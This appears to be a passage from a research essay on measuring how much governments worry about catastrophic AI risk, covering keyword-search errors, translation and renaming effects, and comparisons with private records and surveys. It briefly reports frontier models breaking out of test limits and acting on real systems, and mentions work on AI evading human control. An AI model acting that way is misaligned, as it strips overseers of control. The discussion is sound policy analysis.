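Papyshev and Yarime, in *The state's role in governing artificial intelligence* (2023), avoided mixing genres by studying only national strategies. They gathered 41, then dropped seven that they could not find in English and three, including France's and Spain's, that covered more than AI. The remaining 31 dated from 2017 to 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

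They read each strategy and coded what the government proposed to do, which produced thirteen functions of the state, including research, regulation, data and support for companies. Every strategy dealt with human capital, meaning skills and talent, and 24 dealt with ethics. Eight discussed national security, meaning areas such as cyber defence, policing and border checks. Because they coded actions, a page that warned of catastrophe but proposed nothing would not have shown up in the results.

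They then sorted the thirteen functions into three themes: development, control and promotion. Separately, they fitted a topic model to the same texts and settled on three topics, partly because models with more topics were harder to interpret. They gave the topics the same three names and averaged the two sets of results. From these averages, they classed Japan and South Korea as development countries, where the state leads, and Singapore, India, New Zealand and the United States as promotion countries, where the state mostly encourages others.

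Averaging the two methods obscures a sharp disagreement between them about New Zealand. The topic model assigned more than 70 per cent of the country's document to control, yet New Zealand ended up in the promotion group, so the hand coding must have put promotion more than 40 percentage points ahead of control. It is also unclear which document this was, because New Zealand did not publish what its government calls its first AI strategy until July 2025.

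Elise Antoine and Adam Chalmers, who founded a policy database called x.Machina, made a more recent comparison. In the article that Spill reposted, they scored the latest strategy from each of 56 countries on ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. They say they based the scores on the text rather than on keywords, so two strategies can score similarly even if they use different vocabulary. They then used a clustering method to group countries with similar profiles.

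None of the eight themes is catastrophic risk, so a chapter on extinction could affect a strategy's scores only if it resembled one of those themes, most likely regulation or ethics. The map can show that a government emphasises growth over regulation, but not whether its strategy mentions catastrophic risk.

The two studies disagree about which countries belong together.

| Country | Papyshev and Yarime | x.Machina |
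|---|---|---|
| Japan | Development | Balanced (economic and public) |
| South Korea | Development | Balanced (ethics and regulation) |
| Singapore | Promotion | Balanced (economic and public) |
| India | Promotion | Balanced (economic and public) |
| New Zealand | Promotion | Balanced (ethics and regulation) |
| United States | Promotion | Growth-oriented (climate and data) |

Japan and South Korea are in the same group on the older map, but the newer one puts Japan with Singapore, India and China, and South Korea with Germany and France. Some of this difference may reflect real changes, because the newer x.Machina map uses later documents. Some must come from the choice of themes, since Papyshev and Yarime did not score climate. The four Asian democracies do not form a group of their own on either map, which is another reason to be wary of claims about an Asian way of writing AI policy.

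The United States is in the same cluster as Brazil, Britain and Bangladesh only because Antoine and Chalmers used its 2025 Action Plan rather than the thinner legislative recommendations of March 2026. The same administration issued both documents, and its officials could have held the same beliefs about AI when they wrote each.

The choice of document could matter even more for catastrophic risk. Emphasis on growth runs through a whole strategy, so two documents from one government will probably both contain it. But a warning about loss of control may take up a single paragraph in only one of them, and a researcher who codes the other will miss it.

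Low scores also need careful interpretation. The x.Machina map has a small fourth group (Cyprus, Finland, Jamaica, Malawi and the United Arab Emirates) whose strategies cover all eight themes only lightly. The Emirates appointed a minister for AI in 2017, so its place in this group can hardly mean that its leaders don't care about the technology.

### Speeches, strategies and frames

Iluobe and Selvan's study of African governments usefully covers both national strategies and speeches or statements. They considered using topic models and automated classifiers on the 35 speeches and statements, but decided that the texts were too few and too varied in length, language and genre, so they read each one in full. They coded the national strategies for tone, emphasis on development, attention to safety and depth of the policy framework, and sorted the speakers into development champions, governance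 advocates and strategic balancers.

All fourteen strategies, including the African Union's, placed high emphasis on development. Ratings for attention to safety varied much more, with two strategies rated high, six medium or medium-high and six low. Ethiopia's strategy received a medium-high rating for safety, but its leaders' speeches received a low one. A researcher who collected only speeches would therefore have judged Ethiopia less attentive to safety than one who collected only strategies.

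The safety code covers ethics, governance and risk management in general, so even a high rating did not imply concern about catastrophe. Nigeria's strategy, for example, earned its high rating partly for a formal framework for assessing risk.

Iluobe and Selvan caution that their texts show how governments present AI in public, which may not match what those governments do. This caveat applies well beyond Africa. The speeches came from occasions when AI was the main subject, so their content depended on the occasion and the audience. Language barriers also excluded some material. Iluobe and Selvan do not report a test of agreement between readers, so another reader might have rated Ethiopia's strategy as medium, and nobody knows how often such differences would arise.

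Zhumadilov's *How Governments Frame Artificial Intelligence* has the widest coverage of national strategies, with texts in several languages from 86 countries between 2017 and 2026. Language models extract combinations of Entman's four functions of framing from the strategies, and people check the results. Because the frames come from the texts rather than a fixed list, the method could in principle reveal an unexpected catastrophe frame.

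Each strategy then gets scores for how its emphasis is divided among its frames. The preliminary results suggest that most strategies combine several frames and that building capacity is the most common emphasis. Frames about sovereignty and dependence on foreign technology are concentrated among lower-income countries and middle powers. The abstract does not mention a catastrophe frame, but an abstract of preliminary results would probably leave out a rare one.

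Scores of this kind measure each frame's share of a document's emphasis. If two pages of a 20-page strategy deal with loss of control, that frame has about a tenth of the emphasis. If the next edition keeps both pages and adds 20 more on skills, the share falls to a twentieth, even though the warning is unchanged and the officials may be just as worried as before.

### Salience in a chosen corpus

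All these studies measure salience, the space or emphasis that a subject receives in a particular set of texts. The count of 38 out of 684 is good evidence against a claim that American policy documents are full of warnings about rogue AI, but it does not show that American officials are unworried. Coding with a better language model or a higher kappa would measure salience more accurately, but it still would not show whether officials are worried.

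A reader who assumes how many drafters were worried can use the counts to limit how strongly silence could indicate low concern. Suppose that people concerned about AI pursuing its own goals wrote half of the 684 documents. Silence would be the strongest possible evidence of low concern if those people wrote all 38 documents that mention the risk. Even then, 304 of their 342 documents, or 89 per cent, would be silent, compared with all of the documents by unconcerned drafters. The likelihood ratio would be 1.125, so a document's silence would raise the probability that its drafters were unconcerned from 50 to 53 per cent.

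If only a tenth of the documents came from concerned drafters, the ratio could be as high as 2.25. It could also be 1 in both cases, if unconcerned drafters mentioned the risk just as often, perhaps because they were copying a standard list of threats. To find out which figure is right, a researcher would need evidence from outside the counted documents about which drafters were concerned.

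## When the same worry appears in other words

A search for "catastrophic", "existential" and "extinction" will miss documents in which officials describe the same dangers in other terms, and it may miss far more of them in one country than in another. Precision and recall measure a search's errors. Precision is the share of the documents it returns that express the worry. Recall is the share it returns of all the documents that express the worry.

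Suppose a government has published 50 AI documents, and a specialist who reads them all concludes that 20 express concern about catastrophe. The search returns eight. Six of these are among the 20, but one of the others is about insurance against catastrophic floods and the last is about recording languages close to extinction. Precision is 6/8, or 75 per cent, and recall is 6/20, or 30 per cent. The search puts the prevalence of concern at 8/50, or 16 per cent, when the true figure is 40 per cent. The figures are linked:

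measured prevalence = true prevalence × recall / precision = 0.40 × 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.16

A search gets the total right whenever its precision equals its recall, even if both are 50 per cent and half the documents it returns are wrong. A plausible total is therefore not evidence that the search worked.

A researcher who checks the eight hits will learn the search's precision but not its recall. To estimate recall, they have to read some of the 42 documents that the search did not return. If they read 12 at random and find the worry in four, they can estimate that the search missed the worry in a third of the 42, or 14 documents, which is the correct number here.

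Low recall is most misleading when it varies between countries. If country B's officials express the worry twice as often as country A's but seldom use the three words, a count of those words could make B look less worried than A, even with no false hits.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 50 | 50 |
| Express the worry | 10 (20%) | 20 (40%) |
| Recall of the search | 0.9 | 0.3 |
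| Found by the search | 9 (18%) | 6 (12%) |

The search ranks A above B because its recall is three times as high for A as for B, while B's true rate is only twice A's. A larger corpus would not fix this. With 5,000 documents from each country, the search would still return 18 per cent for A and 12 per cent for B, and the researcher would be more confident in the wrong ranking.

### Systemic, severe and national-security risks

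The EU's usual term is "systemic risk". The AI Act uses it for dangers that come from the most capable general-purpose models and could spread widely through society. The code of practice for those models names four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) note that the code requires companies to assess and reduce the risk of losing control. Few governments have written that risk into rules for companies, yet a reader who searched EU texts only for "extinction" would miss this requirement.

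But adding "systemic risk" to the word list would also bring in a lot of irrelevant text. Bank supervisors use the phrase for failures that spread from one lender to the next, and the EU's Digital Services Act applies it to the effects of large online platforms on elections and children.

"Severe" and "serious" are vaguer still. Ministers at Seoul used "severe risks" for AI that helps people make biological weapons or escapes human oversight, but a "serious incident" under the AI Act can be a single death. A search hit for "catastrophic" may also refer to a smaller disaster than "severe" did at Seoul. SB 53, a Californian law of 2025, counts a risk as catastrophic if a frontier model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people in one incident, or to a billion dollars of damage.

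Security officials use their own terms. In October 2025 Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, spoke of autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". According to a briefing from the House of Lords Library, he then said he would choose his words carefully because of "the risk of hype and scaremongering", and that he was not forecasting Hollywood scenarios. He also said it would be reckless to ignore AI's potential to cause harm. Officials seldom explain their wording in public, so this is unusually good evidence that one of them chose mild words for fear of sounding alarmist, though it doesn't show how large a disaster he had in mind.

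American officials often treat catastrophic risk as a matter of national security. In its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), which announced a new name for the US AI Safety Institute, the Department of Commerce promised to evaluate "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Biosecurity could well include an engineered pandemic. But the department also listed foreign influence and hidden backdoors in rivals' systems among the threats, so the phrase "national security" alone is weak evidence that a text concerns mass death.

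### Human control

On 30 November 2026 the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior members of parliament. News coverage treated his remarks as a major speech on AI. The official account, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), does not contain "catastrophic", "existential" or "extinction", so the three-word search would score it zero.

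Yet loss of control is its main subject. Burnham said AI was close to improving itself without human direction, in ways that people might not understand or be able to control, and called this "a dangerous tipping point". He proposed an international agreement on the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The first of its four parts is that AI does what people want and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.

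Burnham was vaguer about how bad the result might be. The official account refers to "huge risks". In an Associated Press story, ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), he speaks of technology that "creates significant harm". He also says the government's AI Security Institute believes, though not with certainty, that AI could outpace people's ability to oversee it. The institute gave its warning in a four-page letter to him dated the day before, which he asked it to publish (AI Security Institute, 2026). The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. A coder should record a clear worry about loss of control and leave the scale of the harm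 unspecified.

In September, Burnham told the United Nations that Britain would work towards standards for developing the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency, according to a summary in the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). He talked much more about control when he later addressed the committee. Some of that increase probably reflects a change of mind, because he told the committee that self-improving AI had come much closer in recent months.

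Both Britain and China use the phrase. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, issued by its government in October 2023, asks developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The two governments probably differ about which humans should be in charge, and a government can want control over AI in order to censor it. The surrounding sentence is therefore a better guide to what a government means than the phrase itself.

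### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security. Japanese and Korean have separate everyday words for them.

| Language | Safety | National security | Information security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | *anquan* (安全) | *guojia anquan* (国家安全) | *xinxi anquan* (信息安全) |
| Japanese | *anzen* (安全) | *anzen hoshō* (安全保障) | *jōhō sekyuriti* (情報セキュリティ) |
| Korean | *anjeon* (안전) | *anbo* (안보) | *jeongbo boan* (정보보안) |

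*Anquan* can be translated as "safety" or "security", and official Chinese translators have used both. The English text of the 2023 initiative calls for AI to become "more secure, reliable, controllable", where "secure" translates *anquan*. In September 2024, a Chinese standards committee published a framework whose official English title is *AI Safety Governance Framework*. An English reader might conclude that Beijing had moved from security to safety within a year, although the Chinese word was the same.

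Official bilingual texts like these let a researcher compare passages and see which meaning fits. The 2024 framework also describes the risk that future AI might acquire resources by itself, replicate and try to seize control from humans. That passage is about loss of control however one translates *anquan*, and it uses none of the three words in the English search.

Searching in the original language avoids the translator's choices but creates other problems. The Japanese term for national security begins with *anzen*, the word for safety, so a simple search for *anzen* will also return defence papers. It will miss the Japanese name of the country's AI Safety Institute, which uses *sēfuti*, a transliteration of the English word "safety". Korean has a similar problem, because the formal name of its National Security Council contains *anjeon*, the Korean word for safety.

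French speakers also commonly use *sécurité* for both safety and security, and the word appears in the French name of the Canadian AI Safety Institute. When Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name, a French or Chinese translator could have kept the same word.

An English-only corpus also leaves out documents that have no English version. Papyshev and Yarime's study left out seven national strategies for this reason. The omissions may not be random, since governments tend to translate what they want foreigners to read. Suppose a ministry publishes 40 documents and translates ten, mostly for summits. If four of the ten translated documents and six of the other 30 express the worry, the rate is 25 per cent across all the documents but 40 per cent in the English ones. If the ministry mainly translated brochures for investors, the English rate would more likely be too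 low.

### Did the work change with the name?

Governments have dropped the word "safety" from the names of several bodies. If this reflected lower concern, those bodies' work on grave dangers should have shrunk too.

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the 2023 Bletchley summit and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, with Ian Hogarth staying on as chair. The government said it changed the name to reflect "its focus on serious AI risks with security implications", as quoted by the House of Lords Library. Ministers said the institute would not concentrate on bias or freedom of speech, and they added a team on criminal misuse.

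Work on loss of control continued, and may well have grown, after the AI Security Institute dropped "Safety" from its name. A researcher who took the new name as a sign of falling concern would have been wrong about this institute. One of its teams was designing procedures to stop AI systems from undermining human control, while another funded research on aligning AI with human intentions. In December 2025 the institute reported that some of the abilities a model would need to evade control were improving. In October 2026 it described three years of testing frontier models, begun under the old name and continued under the new one.

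The American case is less clear. In June 2025 the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Carvao (2025), by contrast, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competition.

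Some of the evidence supported each side. The centre stayed within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and kept the job of evaluating models for biological, chemical and cyber dangers. Before the change, a NIST list of the centre's work included draft guidelines and a pre-release test of a model, done jointly with the British institute. After the change, the centre evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, worked on AI agents and continued to work with its British counterpart.

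Other tasks disappeared or moved down the list. When the Department of Commerce announced the institute in 2023, it was to develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content. The June 2025 list omits that task but includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. A NIST (2026) presentation from March lists the centre's focus areas as adoption at home and abroad, competition with China, secure deployment and the protection of American AI from adversaries. Testing for dangerous capabilities could fit under secure deployment, but it no longer has a separate heading. Carvao was therefore right about priorities, although the work on weapons continued under the new name.

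The centre's later troubles with staff are harder to connect to its name. The first director left in February 2025, four months before the renaming. A later head, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, and *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026) found no public explanation. By November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The same Associated Press investigation found that officials had asked staff to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*, 2026). The centre receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget.

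The report that publication had stopped needs some qualification. A NIST news list includes practices for responding to incidents during AI training and evaluation, which the centre issued under a name it adopted only in autumn 2026. They may have come out after the November report, or the reporters may not have counted guidance as research. Public output is also a poor guide to what the government is doing. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but not released it, so no public corpus can contain it, whatever its wording.

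The international network of such institutes began work in San Francisco in November 2024 with "AI Safety Institutes" in its name. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. By then its British and American members had dropped "safety" from their own names, so the old name no longer described them. Members had run joint tests before the change, including one on AI agents in 2025, and improving such tests remained their main shared task. The network's founders had also wanted to produce common guidance and include poorer countries. The new name mentions neither goal, though that does not prove members abandoned them.

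### When the word for AI changes

The clearest example of wording changing while the work stayed the same came in September 2026, when President Trump ordered American agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the order on 29 September. Under the order, the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old term in any applicable setting (quoted in Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*). *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the new term covers exactly what American law already defined as AI.

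The centre then changed its name for the second time in sixteen months. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* opens with the June 2025 description of the centre's tasks, with "SI" in place of "AI".

In debates about risk, "superintelligence" used to mean a hypothetical system that outperforms people at every mental task, so officials who used the word were probably thinking about extreme dangers. Now the word may refer to a chatbot that answers questions about tax forms. In November a reporter asked the Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, whether AI might have caused a nationwide halt to flights. He replied, perhaps jokingly, "We call it 'SI' around here". A word list that included "SI" as an abbreviation of the old risk term would count his reply as a warning about superintelligence.

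The order also reduces recall. An archive built by searching for "artificial intelligence" will begin to miss new American documents, though not the old rules, contracts and grants that Stanciuc lists as exempt. American attention to AI could then appear to collapse while the government was writing about it more.

### Preparing for a danger without naming it

Researchers have studied a similar gap in climate policy between what governments say and what they do. Rebecca Romsdahl, an environmental policy researcher at the University of North Dakota, and her colleagues surveyed more than 200 local governments in eleven states of the US Great Plains, where climate change is politically divisive. In a 2017 article for The Conversation, she described officials who were saving energy and preparing for droughts or extreme weather without calling it climate policy. They justified the work by pointing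 to savings and benefits for local resources.

Counting mentions of "climate change" in these governments' plans would have made many of them look inactive. But the survey does not establish that every official who prepared for drought was privately worried about the climate. Farming counties on the Plains have prepared for droughts since long before anyone linked them to carbon dioxide. Governments likewise had reasons to stockpile vaccines before AI could help design a pathogen, so a document about pandemic preparation shows concern about AI only if it connects the danger to AI in some way.

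### Against reading catastrophe into everything

A longer list of search terms can raise recall, but it can also return many documents that don't express the worry. Suppose the researcher with 50 documents adds "safety", "security", "severe" and "human control". The search now returns 40 documents, of which 19 express the worry. Recall rises from 30 to 95 per cent, but precision falls to 47.5 per cent and measured prevalence rises to 80 per cent, twice the true figure. A government that writes mostly about toy safety and password security would appear very worried about catastrophic risk.

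Even technical phrases are unreliable. Stix and colleagues found that "loss of control" can mean a skidding car, an aircraft off its flight path or unauthorised access to personal data. Within AI policy, an American bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal defines it broadly enough to include a system that behaves contrary to its instructions, which would cover a shop's chatbot that offers an unauthorised discount. To separate such cases from grave ones, Stix and colleagues sort events by severity and by how hard they are to stop. Their mildest class, deviation, contains events that cause some harm but are fairly easy to contain.

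A workable rule uses the long list only to find passages and then has people code what each passage describes. They count a passage if the government, in its own voice, presents AI as a possible cause of one of these outcomes:

- death or damage on the scale of a great pandemic or war, whatever the wording;
- AI systems that people cannot correct or stop, excluding faults that are easy to contain;
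- help for people who want to make weapons capable of mass killing.

The coders record separately whether the passage gives the scale of the harm. They put passages that mention a danger in order to dismiss it under another code, and do not count "safety" or "security" without one of these outcomes. Applied to texts that use very different vocabularies, the rule gives these results:

| Text | What it describes | Code |
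|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Possible catastrophic harm from the most capable models | Catastrophe |
| EU code of practice | Loss of control as a systemic risk | Loss of control, scale unstated |
| McCallum's remarks, 2025 | AI that may evade human oversight | Loss of control, scale unstated |
| Department of Commerce statement, 2025 | Biological and chemical dangers | Weapons, scale unstated |
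| Prime Minister's Office on Burnham, 2026 | Self-improving AI beyond human control | Loss of control, scale unstated |
| New Zealand's strategy, 2025 | Security and safety as desirable qualities | Not counted |
| Mullin's remark, 2026 | A halt to flights with an unknown cause | Not counted |

Only documents that state a catastrophic scale certainly count as expressing concern about catastrophe in the strict sense, so a researcher should publish both a lower and an upper figure. If seven of 50 documents state such a scale and another 13 describe a related outcome without giving a scale, the share is between 14 and 40 per cent. Two countries can be ranked reliably only if their ranges do not overlap.

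Coders should read each document in its original language and note the original term beside any translation. Someone should also remove the country's name where possible, because a coder who knows Britain's reputation may find a hidden warning in a British sentence about security and pass over the same sentence from New Zealand.

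## Checking public text against private records, surveys and costly acts

Researchers need records of both public and private statements to find out how far a government's public documents differ from what its officials think. No government has opened all its files on AI catastrophe, so the best-documented cases concern a dictator's view of his enemies, two Cold War crises and an oil company's knowledge of climate change.

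### Four cases with both sides of the record

After invading Iraq in 2003, American forces found that Saddam Hussein had recorded thousands of his own meetings and phone calls. He made the recordings to keep track of what his ministers promised, and he did not expect outsiders to hear them. In 2014, two political scientists compared 58,000 words of these conversations with 330,000 words from his speeches and interviews between 1977 and 2000.

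Their software counted certain kinds of words, such as verbs of threat or cooperation, to score his public and private remarks on four traits: how hostile he thought others were, how hostile his own conduct was, how far he believed he could control events, and how complex his thinking was. The researchers scored his remarks overall and, separately, those about the United States, Iran and Israel, which gave 16 pairs of public and private scores. In 13 pairs, the scores were both above or both below the average for a reference group of world leaders. The number of pairs with scores no more than one standard deviation apart was also 13.

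The gaps that did exist between Saddam's public and private statements went in different directions. In public, he described the United States as more hostile, and Iraq's own actions as less hostile, than he did in private. He also claimed more influence over Israel in public.

One standard deviation is a generous allowance. If leaders' scores follow a bell curve, a leader one standard deviation above average outscores 84 per cent of the others. The software also measured how Saddam talked, not which subjects he avoided. He could have scored identically in both settings without ever mentioning a secret weapons programme in public, which is the kind of omission that matters for AI catastrophe.

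John F. Kennedy recorded meetings too, including some during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. A similar analysis of those recordings found signs that he was belligerent in private early in the crisis. In 2009 the political scientist Jonathan Renshon concluded that Kennedy's public statements were a fair guide to his private beliefs. Both findings could be right, because a president's general outlook may be steady while his view of one emergency changes within days.

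In *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, Katagiri and Min (2018) tested how Soviet public statements, private statements and hostile acts affected the White House's view of Soviet willingness to use force during the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963. The Soviet Union had threatened to cut off Western access to West Berlin. They collected over 18,000 declassified documents from the crisis. Public statements came from an American service that translated foreign broadcasts, and private statements came from diplomatic telegrams about conversations with Soviet officials. To identify hostile acts, they checked 1,601 newspaper articles and found 91 events, 81 of which involved halting or detaining military convoys and transports.

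Soviet acts influenced the White House most, followed by private statements and then public ones. Katagiri and Min also found that public statements were noisier, which fits their argument that a government speaking in public has to address several audiences. Their study does not measure whether Soviet leaders believed what they said, so the White House's greater trust in private statements does not prove that those statements were more honest.

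The largest gap between private records and public text is at ExxonMobil. In 2017 Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes published a study of 187 of the company's documents on climate change, dating from 1977 to 2014. They found that 80 per cent of the internal documents acknowledged that climate change was real and caused by people, but only 12 per cent of the company's paid newspaper columns did, while 81 per cent expressed doubt instead.

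Critics objected that Mobil, a separate firm until 1999, had bought many of the columns, while the internal papers came mostly from Exxon. Supran and Oreskes replied that both firms had misled the public. Whoever is right about the oil companies, the same objection applies to comparing an industry ministry's AI strategy with an intelligence agency's briefing, because different bodies wrote them.

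### Why no correction factor follows

Researchers cannot estimate private belief by multiplying the rate in public texts by a fixed ratio. The ExxonMobil ratio is 80/12, or about 6.7. With that ratio, a government that mentioned catastrophe in 6 per cent of its public AI documents would have a private rate of 40 per cent, but one that mentioned it in 20 per cent would have an impossible rate of 133 per cent. Saddam's remarks about American hostility would need a ratio below 1, because he exaggerated in public.

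In the ExxonMobil study, 83 per cent of the peer-reviewed papers by the company's scientists acknowledged human-caused climate change, about the same share as the internal documents. So the company's statements depended more on who would read them than on whether they were secret. If governments behave similarly, a technical report from an AI safety institute should be closer to officials' private views than a growth strategy is. But ExxonMobil is a poor model for a ministry that is following a template, because the company's columns actively cast doubt on a danger to its main business, whereas most AI strategies just leave catastrophe out.

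### American security professionals in confidence

For AI, the closest equivalent to Saddam's tapes is a confidential survey. Between April and July 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 people who work on national security. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 87 per cent of them were serving or had served in the US government, with a median of ten years' experience.

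Their median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33 per cent, though the middle half of the answers ranged from 15 to 75 per cent. Twenty-six per cent saw at least a one-in-ten chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. Most put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1 per cent.

The difference between these answers suggests that many respondents did not equate loss of control with mass death. "Outside human control" can cover quite small events. Within weeks of the survey's close, developers and testers disclosed several cases in which a frontier model had broken out of its test limits and acted on real systems. A respondent thinking of such incidents could give a high probability without expecting anyone to die.

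The think tank's chief executive and a retired general overstate the result in the foreword when they write that a majority of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable. The figure is 61 per cent of the 56 people who gave definite answers to both questions, or about 34 of the 111 respondents. Nine of those 34 chose the same range for both answers, so their estimate could have been slightly below their own limit. Only about 25 people, less than a quarter of the sample, clearly thought the risk too high.

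The think tank recruited participants through its professional networks and asked them to suggest others. The survey's funder was the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit behind a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that people who consider AI important may be over-represented. If 29 respondents gave catastrophe at least a one-in-ten chance, the share among all 350 people invited could be anywhere from 8 per cent, if no non-respondent would have done so, to 77 per cent, if every non-respondent would have. That range applies only to the people the think tank chose to invite.

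These answers are still good evidence that some people in the American security establishment take catastrophe seriously. They also differ in tone from official text such as the January 2026 AI strategy of the Department of War (the Pentagon), which states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". But many of the respondents may have left government, and some will have served under presidents with quite different AI policies, so their individual views need not match those of the people who now make the decisions.

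### British lawmakers and an advocate's briefings

The campaign group ControlAI, which wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, has questioned and lobbied lawmakers in person. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by García Martínez, describes 140 introductory briefings in Britain between September 2024 and February 2026. Of the participants, 42 per cent were members of the House of Commons, 35 per cent of the House of Lords and 22 per cent of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

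When ControlAI first showed its campaign statement to members of parliament and their staff, the members and staff warned that nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction". More than 100 parliamentarians have now signed it. The first ten were the hardest to recruit, and the pace picked up after 40 or 50, when lawmakers could see colleagues' names on the list. Preference falsification could produce this pattern if many lawmakers had been worried for some time but were waiting for colleagues to sign first.

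The pattern would look the same if most of the lawmakers had never thought about the subject before being briefed. In an earlier account, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) estimated that 80 to 85 per cent of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI and mostly used chatbots for simple tasks such as help with a speech. One staffer thought ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes. Lawmakers like these are more likely to have been silent earlier because they knew little about the subject than because they were concealing their views.

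A lawmaker could also sign the statement sincerely and still think extinction very unlikely. The statement opens by reporting that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called extinction risk a global priority. Signatories themselves affirm only that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and that Britain should keep its promise of binding regulation.

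ControlAI could only brief lawmakers who agreed to a meeting, and a campaigner, García Martínez, wrote the account of what they said. García Martínez recognises that parliamentarians are polite and seldom call an idea stupid, so the account relies on signatures, introductions and offers to host events, and treats compliments with caution. About one in three lawmakers in the earlier meetings signed.

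An assessment by lgonza and a co-author puts the later rate at 48.5 per cent among those who had not backed the campaign before they met ControlAI. The assessment is not fully independent. Its writers disclose that they belong to a group that works with ControlAI and was founded by some of its staff, and that they let ControlAI comment on the draft. They also compare ControlAI's recruitment speed with that of eight other British campaigns. ControlAI gained 125 supporters in 16 months, while the climate campaign Zero Hour gained 246 in about five and a half years. Recruitment speed measures campaigning skill, and it would be just as high if lawmakers had signed to please a persuasive visitor.

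Most of the people ControlAI met were also outside the government. lgonza and the co-author found about one documented ministerial meeting on AI with ControlAI, and at least 530 with the AI industry and its allies. In March 2026 a group of MPs, including eleven co-sponsors from three parties, proposed an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Co-sponsoring it took more commitment than a signature, but a proposal from backbenchers is not evidence of what ministers believe.

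### What Australian ministers read

Confidential advice to ministers is closer to the people who make the decisions. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2025) sets out how officials would create the institute, which the government was about to announce. Officials marked this submission as protected Cabinet material, while a second, for February 2026, has the lower marking "OFFICIAL: Sensitive". The department released both in edited form under freedom of information law (FOI 300439).

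The second submission puts the institute's funding at A$29.8 million over four years from 2025–26, and A$7.9 million a year after that. Its staff would monitor advanced AI, test frontier models and advise agencies and regulators, but would have no statutory powers and no enforcement role. Officials planned four teams, including one to run hands-on tests for "emerging capabilities, risks and failure modes" and another to deal with the intelligence agencies, among others.

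The readable text doesn't mention catastrophe, extinction or loss of control. Officials come closest when they write of reducing "avoidable harm from advanced AI", which could cover a system that resists being switched off or one that gives bad tax advice.

Even the Cabinet-level paper is partly about presentation. Officials told ministers that the announcement would reaffirm Australia's commitment as a signatory of the Bletchley and Seoul declarations and the Paris statement. They had also supplied a draft media release, talking points and a list of interested organisations at the request of the minister's office.

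The redactions make the silence harder to interpret. Besides the exemptions for Cabinet and deliberative material, the department used one for information that could damage national security in the sections on setting up the institute and on its priority safety work, and for the title of an attachment. The redacted passages might discuss grave dangers, or they might equally name a foreign partner or describe a computer system.

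Suppose, using invented numbers, that a concerned department would mention catastrophe in 60 per cent of such submissions and an unconcerned one in 10 per cent. If the whole text were open, finding no mention would have a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.40, or 2.25, and would raise the probability of no concern from 50 to 69 per cent. If redactions hid half of all mentions, the readable text would contain no mention in 95 per cent of an unconcerned department's submissions and 70 per cent of a concerned one's. The ratio would drop to 1.36 and the probability to 58 per cent, not much above the figure for a single growth strategy.

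### Britain's public and classified risk assessments

Officials also edit Britain's National Risk Register, the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment, which the government uses to plan for emergencies. They leave out some sensitive material, so a danger missing from the register may be missing from both versions or only from the public one.

The register may also omit a danger because of its scope. Officials describe a reasonable worst case for each danger and estimate its likelihood over the next five years, or two years for deliberate attacks. An official who was sure that AI would escape human control in 2035 could leave it out because that date is too far away. Slower dangers are classed as "chronic" risks. The 2023 register included AI among these, and the government later began to publish them in a separate document, which a researcher should read before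 concluding that a danger was omitted. "Catastrophic" also has a broader meaning in the register, where it is the highest level of impact and starts at about 1,000 deaths, far fewer than a great pandemic would cause.

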